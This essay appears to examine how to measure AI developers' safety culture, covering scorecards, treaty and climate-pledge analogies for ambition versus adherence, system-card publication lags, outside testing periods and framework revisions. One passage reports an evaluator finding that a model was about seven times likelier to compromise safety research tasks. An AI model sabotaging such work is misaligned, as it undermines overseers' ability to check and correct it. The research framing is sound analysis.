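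Wang and colleagues gave high scores to two of the three companies criticised here, with 83.3% for OpenAI and 76.7% for Google. These scores are consistent with the criticism because Wang and colleagues credited documented steps towards the White House commitments and did not count lobbying or commercial conduct. A company can therefore score high on adherence while behaving in ways that experts see as a sign of weak commitment to safety.

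The Index has its own weaknesses as a research tool. The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the seven agreed. Because the weights are discretionary, two experts who agree on all the facts could still give a company different grades. Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from a D in the previous edition to an F, which may be partly because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the current harms domain. xAI now has an F in that domain.

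Disclosure affects these grades as well. Five companies answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and they hold the top five places. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also gives the experts more evidence to credit, and the Index counts participation as an indicator. The grades don't show how much each explanation contributes. Z.ai's fifth place, at least, means little because it beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01.

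### Using a scorecard as a criterion

A scorecard is most useful for comparing companies on a common list. The Index and the study by Wang and colleagues both cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and rank them in the same order except that Anthropic and OpenAI trade places. The two lists of indicators differ a good deal, so the gap between those two companies and Meta probably doesn't come from one team's choice of questions. But companies score higher on both for publishing information, and that shared bias could explain the agreement.

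Neither can reveal conduct that a company does not disclose. A company could run a careful test, find a serious problem and release the model anyway, and still earn its point for red-teaming. A researcher interested in safety culture would care most about the decision to release.

A yes-or-no score also doesn't show when a company acted. A company that began outside red-teaming a month after signing gets the same point as one that began just before the cut-off date. Apple's low score is partly due to timing, because it had five months between signing and the end of 2024, while the first seven companies had seventeen. The scores also don't show why a company failed. A zero for model-weight security could mean that a company neglected the work, kept it secret or had few weights worth stealing, and only neglect would count against its safety culture.

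Wang and colleagues published a justification for each of their 480 scores, so a researcher could repair some of these faults before comparing the scores with any measure of culture. The researcher could remove the automatic passes and treat silence about matters that a company never promised to disclose as missing data instead of failure. The researcher would also have to drop the indicator for whether a company gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority, because a culture survey might include a similar question. Only Google and Inflection passed that indicator. Inflection's overall score was 36.7%, and the two highest scorers overall, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not pass.

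## Why companies that promise more can score worse

Wang and colleagues scored every company on the same 30 indicators. Safety frameworks are harder to compare because each developer writes its own, and some promise far more than others. A developer's ambition, meaning how demanding its commitments are, confounds comparisons of adherence. Demanding promises are easier to break, so an adherence record partly reflects what the company chose to promise.

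Suppose company A makes five easy promises, such as publishing a system card on release day, and five hard ones, such as holding back a finished model until outside testers have approved it. Company B makes only the five easy ones. The promises fall due with every new model, and over many releases the companies build up these records:

| Company | Easy promises kept | Hard promises kept | Overall |
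|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| B | 90% | None made | 90% |

A does better than B on the promises that both companies made and keeps half of a set of hard promises that B never attempted, yet its overall score is 17.5 points lower. A survey that correctly rated A's safety culture above B's would look wrong when compared with these scores. A could also immediately raise its score to 95% by withdrawing its hard promises, even if it never held back a model again. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version of Anthropic's RSP, has written that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had thought it dishonourable to weaken it later.

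### The same problem in treaty research

By the mid-1990s, several scholars of international law had found that states generally comply with their treaties, although hardly anyone enforces them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that most treaties ask states for only modest changes from what they would have done anyway. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding did any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where the cuts reduced rehearsals, and in a rival district that made no cuts. The totals are about the same, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music, and she didn't consider how difficult the pieces were.

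Downs and colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how much states must change their behaviour to comply, compared with how they would have acted if the treaty had never existed. Nobody can directly observe that alternative, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the treaty was signed or from the trend beforehand, though they admit that both estimates are crude. By the first method, OpenAI's promise to the White House to report publicly was shallow, because the company had already published a system card for GPT-4 four months earlier.

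They also used a simple model to show why states that comply with shallow treaties may not comply with deeper ones. Two states with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and each can gain in the short run by cheating. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer punishments, and in their example even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Similarly, an AI developer's perfect record on promises that are easy to keep is weak evidence that it would keep a promise to pause development while its rivals carried on.

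Later researchers asked whether treaties change behaviour or merely attract states that would have behaved well anyway. They studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons had estimated in 2000 that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) re-examined the same data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions, so much of the good behaviour came before the promise. Von Stein then used a statistical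 model that accounted for unmeasured motives, such as a government's belief in open markets, that could affect both signing and later behaviour. She concluded that the commitment itself had little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Governments that don't intend to comply mostly stay out, and those that sign have staked their reputations and try harder when compliance becomes difficult. They also argued that most of the gap between the two estimates came from other modelling choices, such as how each study handled time. For their own estimate, they matched 42 to 47 new signatories with non-signatories that had the same recent record of restrictions and similar income, trade and other characteristics. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points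 less likely to impose restrictions (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

That interval is wide, and matching can balance only the characteristics that researchers have measured. In a later review, Simmons called the available methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect". The two sides still disagree about how much a treaty constrains the states that sign it, but both accept that those states differ from the ones that do not sign.

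Screening partly helps a study of safety culture. Treaty scholars try to remove the differences that existed before anyone signed, because they want to know what the promise adds. A researcher checking a culture survey wants to detect some of those prior differences, because a company that already takes safety seriously may keep its promises for that reason. But companies also differ beforehand in wealth and product plans, and these differences remain confounds.

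### What happened to corporate climate targets

Only a few AI developers have made comparable commitments, most of them recently. Corporate climate targets provide a much larger sample of voluntary promises with deadlines. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms that had set targets for cutting emissions by 2020, using the firms' own reports to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures. By their count, 633 firms (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) failed. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing an outcome.

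Finnair's target was one of those that disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline's 2020 financial statements did not mention it. Finnair had instead set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

The success rate is 88% if these vanished targets are left out and 61% if they all count as misses. For firms that had promised to cut total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could check the vanished targets against disclosed emissions, and found that 63% would have been missed. If that share held for all 320 firms, the true success rate would be about 72%. An AI developer's record could be inflated in the same way, so assessors need to keep their own list of commitments from the day each one is published.

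The evidence that ambitious climate targets fail more often is weak. Jiang and colleagues found no association between a target's ambition and failure. But declared failures are only about a fifth of the targets that firms did not report meeting, so this result doesn't show whether firms quietly dropped the harder ones. The pattern across industries suggests that some did. In the energy sector, where cutting emissions is difficult, only two firms declared a failure, while about 39% let their targets disappear. Counting only declared failures could therefore hide the effect of difficulty.

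*The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016) found that firms with more difficult carbon targets completed a higher percentage of them, although the link was weaker where firms paid managers for results. Difficult targets may motivate people, or capable firms may choose difficult targets. In the second case, the targets screen firms, much as von Stein thought Article VIII screened states.

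The answer also depends on how researchers define ambition. Between September 2020 and January 2021, 829 climate negotiators and scientists rated their own countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement, which lets each government set its own. Those who thought their country's pledge was ambitious for its economic strength were also more confident that the country would honour it. But respondents had less confidence in more ambitious pledges when ambition was measured against an independent estimate of what each country must do to limit warming to 1.5°C. Optimism may partly explain the first result, since the same people supplied both ratings, and neither result measures whether countries kept their pledges. The relationship could similarly reverse for AI developers, since a small company's framework could be ambitious for its budget and still fall far short of what its models require.

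### Four ways to correct for ambition

The simplest correction is to compare companies only on commitments that all of them have made. A then beats B by 95% to 90%, which is the right order. But the promises that everyone makes tend to be the easy ones, which reveal the least about culture. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 95% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need more than 400 independent outcomes from each company. If the gap on hard promises were 50% to 32%, about 120 would be enough. This restriction also removes any commitment that makes one developer stand out. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework described in detail something like an executive officer responsible for risk. Eight of the other eleven scored zero or close to it, so a list of common commitments would not include this one.

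A second approach keeps the hard promises and adjusts for their difficulty. Item-response models, which testing agencies use to compare students who sat different exam questions, can do this. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

log-odds of keeping a promise = company's tendency to keep promises − difficulty of the promise

This is the earlier model of adherence with everything except difficulty folded into one number for each company. The calculation for A and B has four steps:

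1. Convert the percentages into odds. A keeps easy promises at odds of 19 to 1 (95% against 5%) and hard ones at 1 to 1. B keeps easy ones at 9 to 1.
2. Estimate the difference in difficulty. A's odds are 19 times lower on the hard promises.
3. Assume that hard promises lower every company's odds by the same factor. B's odds on them would then be 9 to 19, or a 32% chance.
4. Compare the companies on all ten promises. B would keep about 61% of them, the average of 90% and 32%, against A's 72.5%.

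The adjustment puts A ahead, but the 32% is a prediction about promises B never made, based entirely on A's record. If A had kept 40% of its hard promises, B's predicted rate would be 24%, and if A had kept 60%, it would be 42%. Researchers cannot tell from these data whether the promises are hard for everyone or A is unusually bad at keeping them. To find out, they would need several companies to attempt overlapping sets of promises.

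The model also doesn't account for how companies choose their promises. Companies tend to avoid promises they expect to break, so B may have left out the hard ones because it would have kept even fewer than 32% of them. Correcting for this requires a separate equation for which promises a company makes, which reopens von Stein's dispute with Simmons and Hopkins. The model also assumes that outcomes are independent, although one late system card can make a company miss several commitments at once. And a company that has kept every promise has no finite score, because a higher estimate of its tendency to keep promises always fits its record better. A researcher can fix that by assuming a likely range of scores, but with a dozen companies the results would depend heavily on that assumption.

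Reporting ambition and adherence as separate numbers requires no predictions. Company A would have ten promises and 72.5% adherence, and Company B would have five promises and 90%. Readers could see that B's higher percentage comes from a shorter and easier list. They would have to decide which company had done better, and the adherence figure would still be misleading if quoted alone.

Ambition is also hard to measure. Counting promises gives a pledge to publish a report the same weight as a pledge to stop training. Stelling and colleagues' framework scores are more informative, but even a detailed text can be hard to score. They note that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so the required standard can fall when a rival becomes less careful, even if the wording stays the same. Pledges can also be vague. Torstad and Wiborg (2023) point out that many national climate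 pledges lack technical details needed to interpret them. An AI developer could likewise promise "world-class security" and look ambitious without committing to anything specific.

The last option is to score what companies do, regardless of what they promised. Assessors could record, for every major model from every company, whether outside experts tested it before release and whether the company waited for their results. A would get credit each time it waited, and B would get none if it never did. Treaty researchers were able to compare signatories with non-signatories on Article VIII because they had data on both groups' restrictions. This method also gives companies credit for safety work they never promised.

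However, a practice score measures general safety conduct, so it would no longer show whether a company keeps its promises. Wealth would still be a confound, and researchers could not use the score to check a measure of safety culture that also counts outside testing. Companies that have promised nothing may also publish nothing, so the assessor would have to guess what they do. The score must also exclude practices that don't apply to a company, or it will give automatic passes, as Wang and colleagues did on watermarking.

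The second and fourth methods, used together, are probably the most useful for checking a measure of safety culture. A researcher could choose a few demanding practices that matter for every developer, record whether each company had promised them, and compare companies on each practice. Using the same list for every company would make it easier to estimate how difficult the practices are, and recording the promises would distinguish broken promises from promises never made. With so few developers, though, the comparison would show only large differences.

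### Whether ambition is itself a sign of culture

All these corrections, except reporting two numbers, remove ambition or work around it. One objection is that a company with a good safety culture will make harder promises because its staff and leaders want to be held to them. If so, a researcher who removes ambition also removes part of what the survey should predict. The finding that firms with harder climate targets completed more of them gives this some support. So does *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021), which found that companies that made climate commitments later cut their emissions further.

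How serious the objection is depends on how the researcher makes the correction. Adjusting for the difficulty of each promise allows a fair test of whether companies with better culture are more likely to keep a promise of a given difficulty. That comparison doesn't penalise A for making hard promises. Adjusting for each company's overall ambition score is riskier. If culture produced most of that ambition, companies with equal scores would also tend to have similar cultures, and the survey would have little left to predict. It would be better to treat ambition as a second outcome and test separately whether the survey predicts it.

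The opposite objection is that companies make bold promises for publicity and should get no credit until they keep them. The climate evidence supports this objection more strongly. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate, we need to hold companies to account* criticizes a system that "rewards ambition over action". Jiang and colleagues found that firms gained better media coverage and higher environmental ratings after announcing their 2020 targets. When firms missed those targets, neither their coverage nor their ratings fell significantly, and the news media reported only three of the 88 failures. All three firms had admitted the failure in their own reports, so they were among the most candid. Firms that set targets in later years also tended to have worse environmental records, as one would expect if companies had learned that announcing a target helped them and missing it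 did them little harm.

Distant deadlines make such promises even easier to make. Net-zero targets stretch over several decades and across changes of leadership (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026), so the executives who announce a target can enjoy the praise and leave the expense to their successors. AI commitments usually fall due sooner, but they can be just as easy to make.

An ambitious promise is therefore better evidence of safety culture when the company spends money on it at the time, for example by hiring a testing team or giving outsiders access to its models. Legal penalties also raise the potential cost of an ambitious promise, so a demanding framework exposes a large developer to more risk under California's law than it did in 2023. But these penalties give a cautious legal department a reason to remove demanding promises, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what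 counts as a violation. A modest framework written since the law took effect may therefore reflect legal advice more than a weak safety culture.

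## Release records: does the system card arrive with the model?

Researchers can compare all developers on whether they publish safety results by the day a model comes out, whether or not they promised to. Researchers can also check this often. Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, has sixteen entries for Gemini models dated between February and early November 2026, whereas the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework fell only once. Anyone can look up the dates of releases and cards.

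A late system card may mean that managers chose speed over safety. But delaying a finished model for a few days is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, so a company that always publishes on time has passed a fairly easy test.

### Measuring the lag

The lag is the number of days from when a model first becomes publicly available to when its first system card with safety results is published. A model is publicly available once anyone can sign up or pay to use it, even if the developer calls it a preview. Access for a few chosen partners doesn't count as public availability.

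The delay between a model's release and its system card ends only when the developer publishes the result of at least one safety test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models whose weights anyone can download, found that safety sections often rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" and do not describe how anyone tested for it. Such a card would not end the delay. The result can also appear in a companion document, such as Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the severe risks in the company's safety framework.

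Companies revise their system cards, which can make the lag between a model's release and its card look longer than it was. Google's list gives only the date of each card's latest update, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025. The first card came out in April, so relying on the list would give a lag of 94 days instead of 23. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card lists what changed between versions, which helps, but assessors should still save a copy of every card when it first appears.

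Some released models still have no system card. Their lag can't be recorded as a number of days, but leaving them out would make the company look prompter than it is. Statisticians call such observations censored, because we know only that the lag is longer than the time since release.

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer, has released ten models. Six got a card on release day and two got one on day 20. The other two have none, although one came out 400 days ago and the other only ten days ago. The average lag of the eight published cards is five days, which ignores the missing ones. A standard method called the Kaplan-Meier estimator uses every release for as long as anyone has been able to observe it:

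1. On release day, six of the ten models get a card, which leaves 40% without one.
2. Only three of the remaining four are at least 20 days old. Two of those three get a card on day 20, so a third of them still have none.
3. The estimated share without a card after day 20 is one third of 40%, or about 13%. The other 87% have one.

This method assumes that the newest model will follow the same pattern as the older ones. It does not suit a release if the company has announced that it won't publish a card, and assessors should record the missing card as a final outcome. With only a few releases per company, it may be enough to report the share that had a card on release day and the share that had one after 30 days.

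An average publication lag covers only models whose safety results were published, so it is least informative for companies that rarely publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch. An average lag would therefore leave out more than 96% of the releases. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, but the companies may have tested them privately, and a missing system card is a lapse only if the developer had promised one.

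### Fifteen releases

The table applies the definition to releases from early 2025 to November 2026. The dates of Google's cards from Gemini 3 Pro onwards come from Google's list, and xAI dated its Grok 4 card. Most of the other dates come from journalists and outside researchers. "Unconfirmed" means that the date is missing from the data, not that the card was late.

| Release | First public availability | First card with safety results | Lag in days |
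|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | Exact number unconfirmed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None; OpenAI ruled one out | No card |
| Grok 4 | By 17 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | At least 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | Disputed |
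| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | Disputed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | Disputed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Early September 2026 | With the release | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not before 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | At most 13 |
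| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Deep research and Grok 4 are the clearest cases of late system cards. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) found that OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before its card. xAI's Grok 4 was already in public use on 17 July, when Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that it had no card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 34 days later. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but in Seoul it had promised transparency about its risk assessments.

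Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before the card came out, but he gave no results. If so, xAI did the safety work and was late only in telling the public, which the lag alone doesn't show.

Some evidence suggests that documentation habits differ by company. In the study of open-weight models, a card's safety content was more closely related to the model's developer than to its popularity, which explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough the documentation was. A consistent culture within each company could produce this pattern, but so could a template that every team fills in.

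Companies can also change their publication habits quickly. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's card 23 days late, but eight months later it published Gemini 3 Pro's card with the model, an improvement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted at the time. xAI has published cards for later models, including the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). A company's average over two years would not show these changes.

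### Previews and smaller releases

Google disputed that Gemini 2.5 Pro's card was late. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the model became free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said it had no card because the company considered it an "experimental" release. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported that a six-page card appeared two weeks later, and that a fuller technical report would follow once the final version was generally available. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes this order as the company's normal practice.

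The card was early relative to general availability, but people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and a user deciding whether to trust it needs the same information. Google's later conduct also weakens its argument, because it published cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the day each launched as a preview.

Whether the delay broke Google's Seoul commitments is disputed. In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers called it a "failure to honour" the commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). One defence of Google is that the commitments call for companies to report their models' capabilities publicly, but not necessarily at release. The natural reading is that the report should come in time to be useful, but the wording is ambiguous. An assessor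 could reasonably record a 23-day lag and mark compliance with the commitment as "disputed".

OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no system card with GPT-4.1, a family of models that beat some of its contemporaries at programming. A spokesperson said that it was not a frontier model and would therefore get no separate card. OpenAI may well have kept its word, since the White House promise of public reports covered only models more powerful than any then available. But if each developer decides which of its models count as frontier, it can excuse any missing card after the fact. Assessors need their own rule, written before the release, such as counting every new general-purpose model that a company sells under its own name.

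Restricted releases can make a system card look late. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that Google was giving Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google dated the model's card 13 October, the same day as a post on its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Counting from the partners' access gives a lag of 13 days, but that would penalise a developer for letting defenders prepare before everyone else gets the model. The lag shouldn't be counted from an announcement either. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced that model on 28 October, 13 days before the general release announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

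### The "Pro" versions

In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a much more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro, on the same day. The system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means "state of the art"), Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected that they could find no published safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro, which they thought was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research.

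They had noticed the gap by accident. They meant to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Thinking but spent $6,000 running it on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead. The Pro version did surprisingly well, scoring 78.3% without tools on questions about scientific figures, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either, so they had nothing to check their result against.

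Readers pointed out that the practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025 and that other people had already discussed it. The two critics then added a prominent correction. They accepted that a Pro version is probably the Thinking model with extra computation to produce several lines of reasoning and pick the best. One commenter described what seems to be OpenAI's position, that the company's tests of the underlying model should already establish that it is safe however people run it. A determined user could partly reproduce a Pro version anyway, by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer.

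This is a good reply to the charge that OpenAI released an untested model, but it doesn't fully answer the critics' remaining point, that the public is exposed to the whole system and that it is more capable than the model inside it. OpenAI has treated this difference as important at least once. In the GPT-5 system card, it explained that it had also run its biological tests on the Pro version, because the ordinary version was close to the "High" threshold and extra computation could raise some scores. Nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed the same check. The critics themselves thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because of OpenAI's other safeguards.

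Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* suggests a way to judge such cases. Google relied on its tests of Gemini 3 Pro for the severe risks in its framework, reasoning that Flash is less capable and that Pro had not reached any critical level. That inference is sound if Flash is weaker. For its Pro versions, OpenAI has to argue from a weaker system to a stronger one, which works only if the weaker system was well below the threshold. Assessors could therefore accept another model's card when the tested system is at least as capable as the released one, and otherwise record the case as disputed.

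### Google's account of Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

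Gallagher gives the watchdog's account of Google's replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

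The inference is plausible. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, much closer to the upgraded Deep Think's score than to Gemini 3 Pro's. But longer reasoning alone can raise scores a great deal, so the benchmark doesn't prove which model Deep Think was using.

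The lag can be coded in three ways. If Google's account is right and an older card can cover an update, the lag is zero. If Gallagher is right, the lag is seven days, because the card for the underlying model would be Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). If Deep Think needed its own card, that card was still missing in November 2026, when Google's list had no entry for the update. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is a precedent for a separate card. For the 2026 update, Google did publish *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, a note that reports the model's results on capability benchmarks.

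Google promised in its framework to evaluate its models, which it can do without publishing the results. If it ran the further tests thoroughly before launch, it kept that promise even though the public saw no card. Outsiders can't judge this without the test records. Deep Think is probably not an isolated case, since *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) observes that developers rarely revise their documentation after major capability updates.

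### How much the coding changes the result

These disputes affect the totals more than any error in reading dates. Excluding Gemini 4 Argon and the three releases with unconfirmed cards leaves eleven of the fifteen. A strict assessor, who counts from first public use and expects a card for every separately named product, would find four of the eleven on time (36%). A lenient assessor, who accepts every reason the developers gave, would drop GPT-4.1 and find eight of the remaining ten on time (80%). For OpenAI alone, the share rises from one in five under the strict standard to three in four under the lenient one.

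Neither percentage estimates the rate for the whole industry, because the list overrepresents releases that people argued about. Even so, a culture survey could appear to predict punctuality under one rule but not the other. Researchers should choose their main rule before they see the survey scores, and report the results under both.

### Punctuality and quality

A system card can be published on time and still contain very little. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven companies had reported by July 2025. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had described more than ten tests related to biological and chemical weapons, with human and AI results for comparison. The institute rated this reporting as highly detailed and Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. DeepSeek had reported no such tests for its R1 model.

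System cards have grown longer since then. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first card had six pages. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90, with separate sections on outside testing for biological, cyber and manipulation risks. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) treats a card of over 200 pages as routine for Anthropic. But longer cards are not necessarily easier to use. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that developers often test different things, and that even when they report the same benchmark, they may run it with different tools or settings.

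*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how far outsiders can verify system cards. It compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because these depended on internal testing systems, very large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to the public. The researchers found similar practices at the other two companies. Anthropic gave more information than they did about how its models compared with rivals and about contamination (the leaking of test questions into training data), but it had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

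The most serious criticism from Simula's researchers concerns how Anthropic presented the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in the card, but the researchers thought the company had placed it quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Measuring only how long after release a card appears would not detect such problems. Anthropic has been more direct at other times. In the summary of Fable 5.1's card, it wrote that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

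The contents of a system card also depend on how much time the testers had. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that companies and outside evaluators have disclosed. The table gives the more recent ones.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time for testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
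| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release; three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
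| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted that long. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long. Developers who fix a launch date early can publish the system card on time by giving testers less time, so punctuality and thoroughness may even conflict.

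Chen compiled his figures with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some of them by hand. Many companies had outside testing but didn't disclose how long it lasted, and an evaluator who gets a model seven days before launch may not spend all seven testing it. Several of the shortest periods are public because Anthropic reported them in its own system cards, so marking companies down for short access could penalize the more candid ones. An assessor could avoid this by scoring disclosure separately from length of access and counting an undisclosed period as a failure to disclose.

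### What the law changes

Since January 2026, an on-time system card from a large developer may show only that the company is complying with SB 53, which requires a report at deployment. In the model of adherence set out earlier, that requirement raises the legal-force term for every large developer. Suppose two companies differ by one point on the culture term and, without the law, would publish 50% and 73% of their cards on time. If legal force adds three points for each, the rates become 95% and 98%. The companies' cultures differ as much as before, but a researcher would need hundreds of releases from each to detect the difference.

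SB 53 can't explain why all the recent system cards were on time. Google published Gemini 3 Pro's card on time six weeks before the law took effect. California had already enacted the law by then, but public criticism of the Gemini 2.5 Pro delay may have influenced Google as much.

A late card from a company covered by the law is now stronger evidence of a problem than it was in 2025, because the company has broken its promise despite the threat of a penalty. Whether Deep Think or a Pro version counts as a new model also has legal consequences, and lawyers will probably shape the answer. Developers are likely to differ in more informative ways on matters the law leaves to them, such as how long they give outside testers and how prominently the card reports bad results.

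Publication lags varied most in 2025, before the law applied. A researcher who surveys developers' staff in 2027 cannot use those lags to test whether a measure of culture predicts later behaviour. By then, nearly every large developer may be publishing on time, leaving little variation to predict.

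## Comparing successive versions of safety frameworks

A developer can later rewrite the framework that set out what it had to do before releasing a model. An assessor who reads only the latest version will miss any promises the developer has removed. Comparing versions uncovers those promises and can also show how the developer treats commitments that have become inconvenient.

### Coding a change

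The assessor puts two versions side by side, matches them provision by provision, and records five things about each difference:

- Direction: whether the new wording demands more of the developer, demands less, or makes the same demand more clearly.
- Notice: whether the developer announced the change, only listed it in a change log, or did neither.
- Timing: whether the change came before or after the old provision would have applied.
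- Reason: the developer's own explanation.
- Exchange: anything the developer added to make up for the change.

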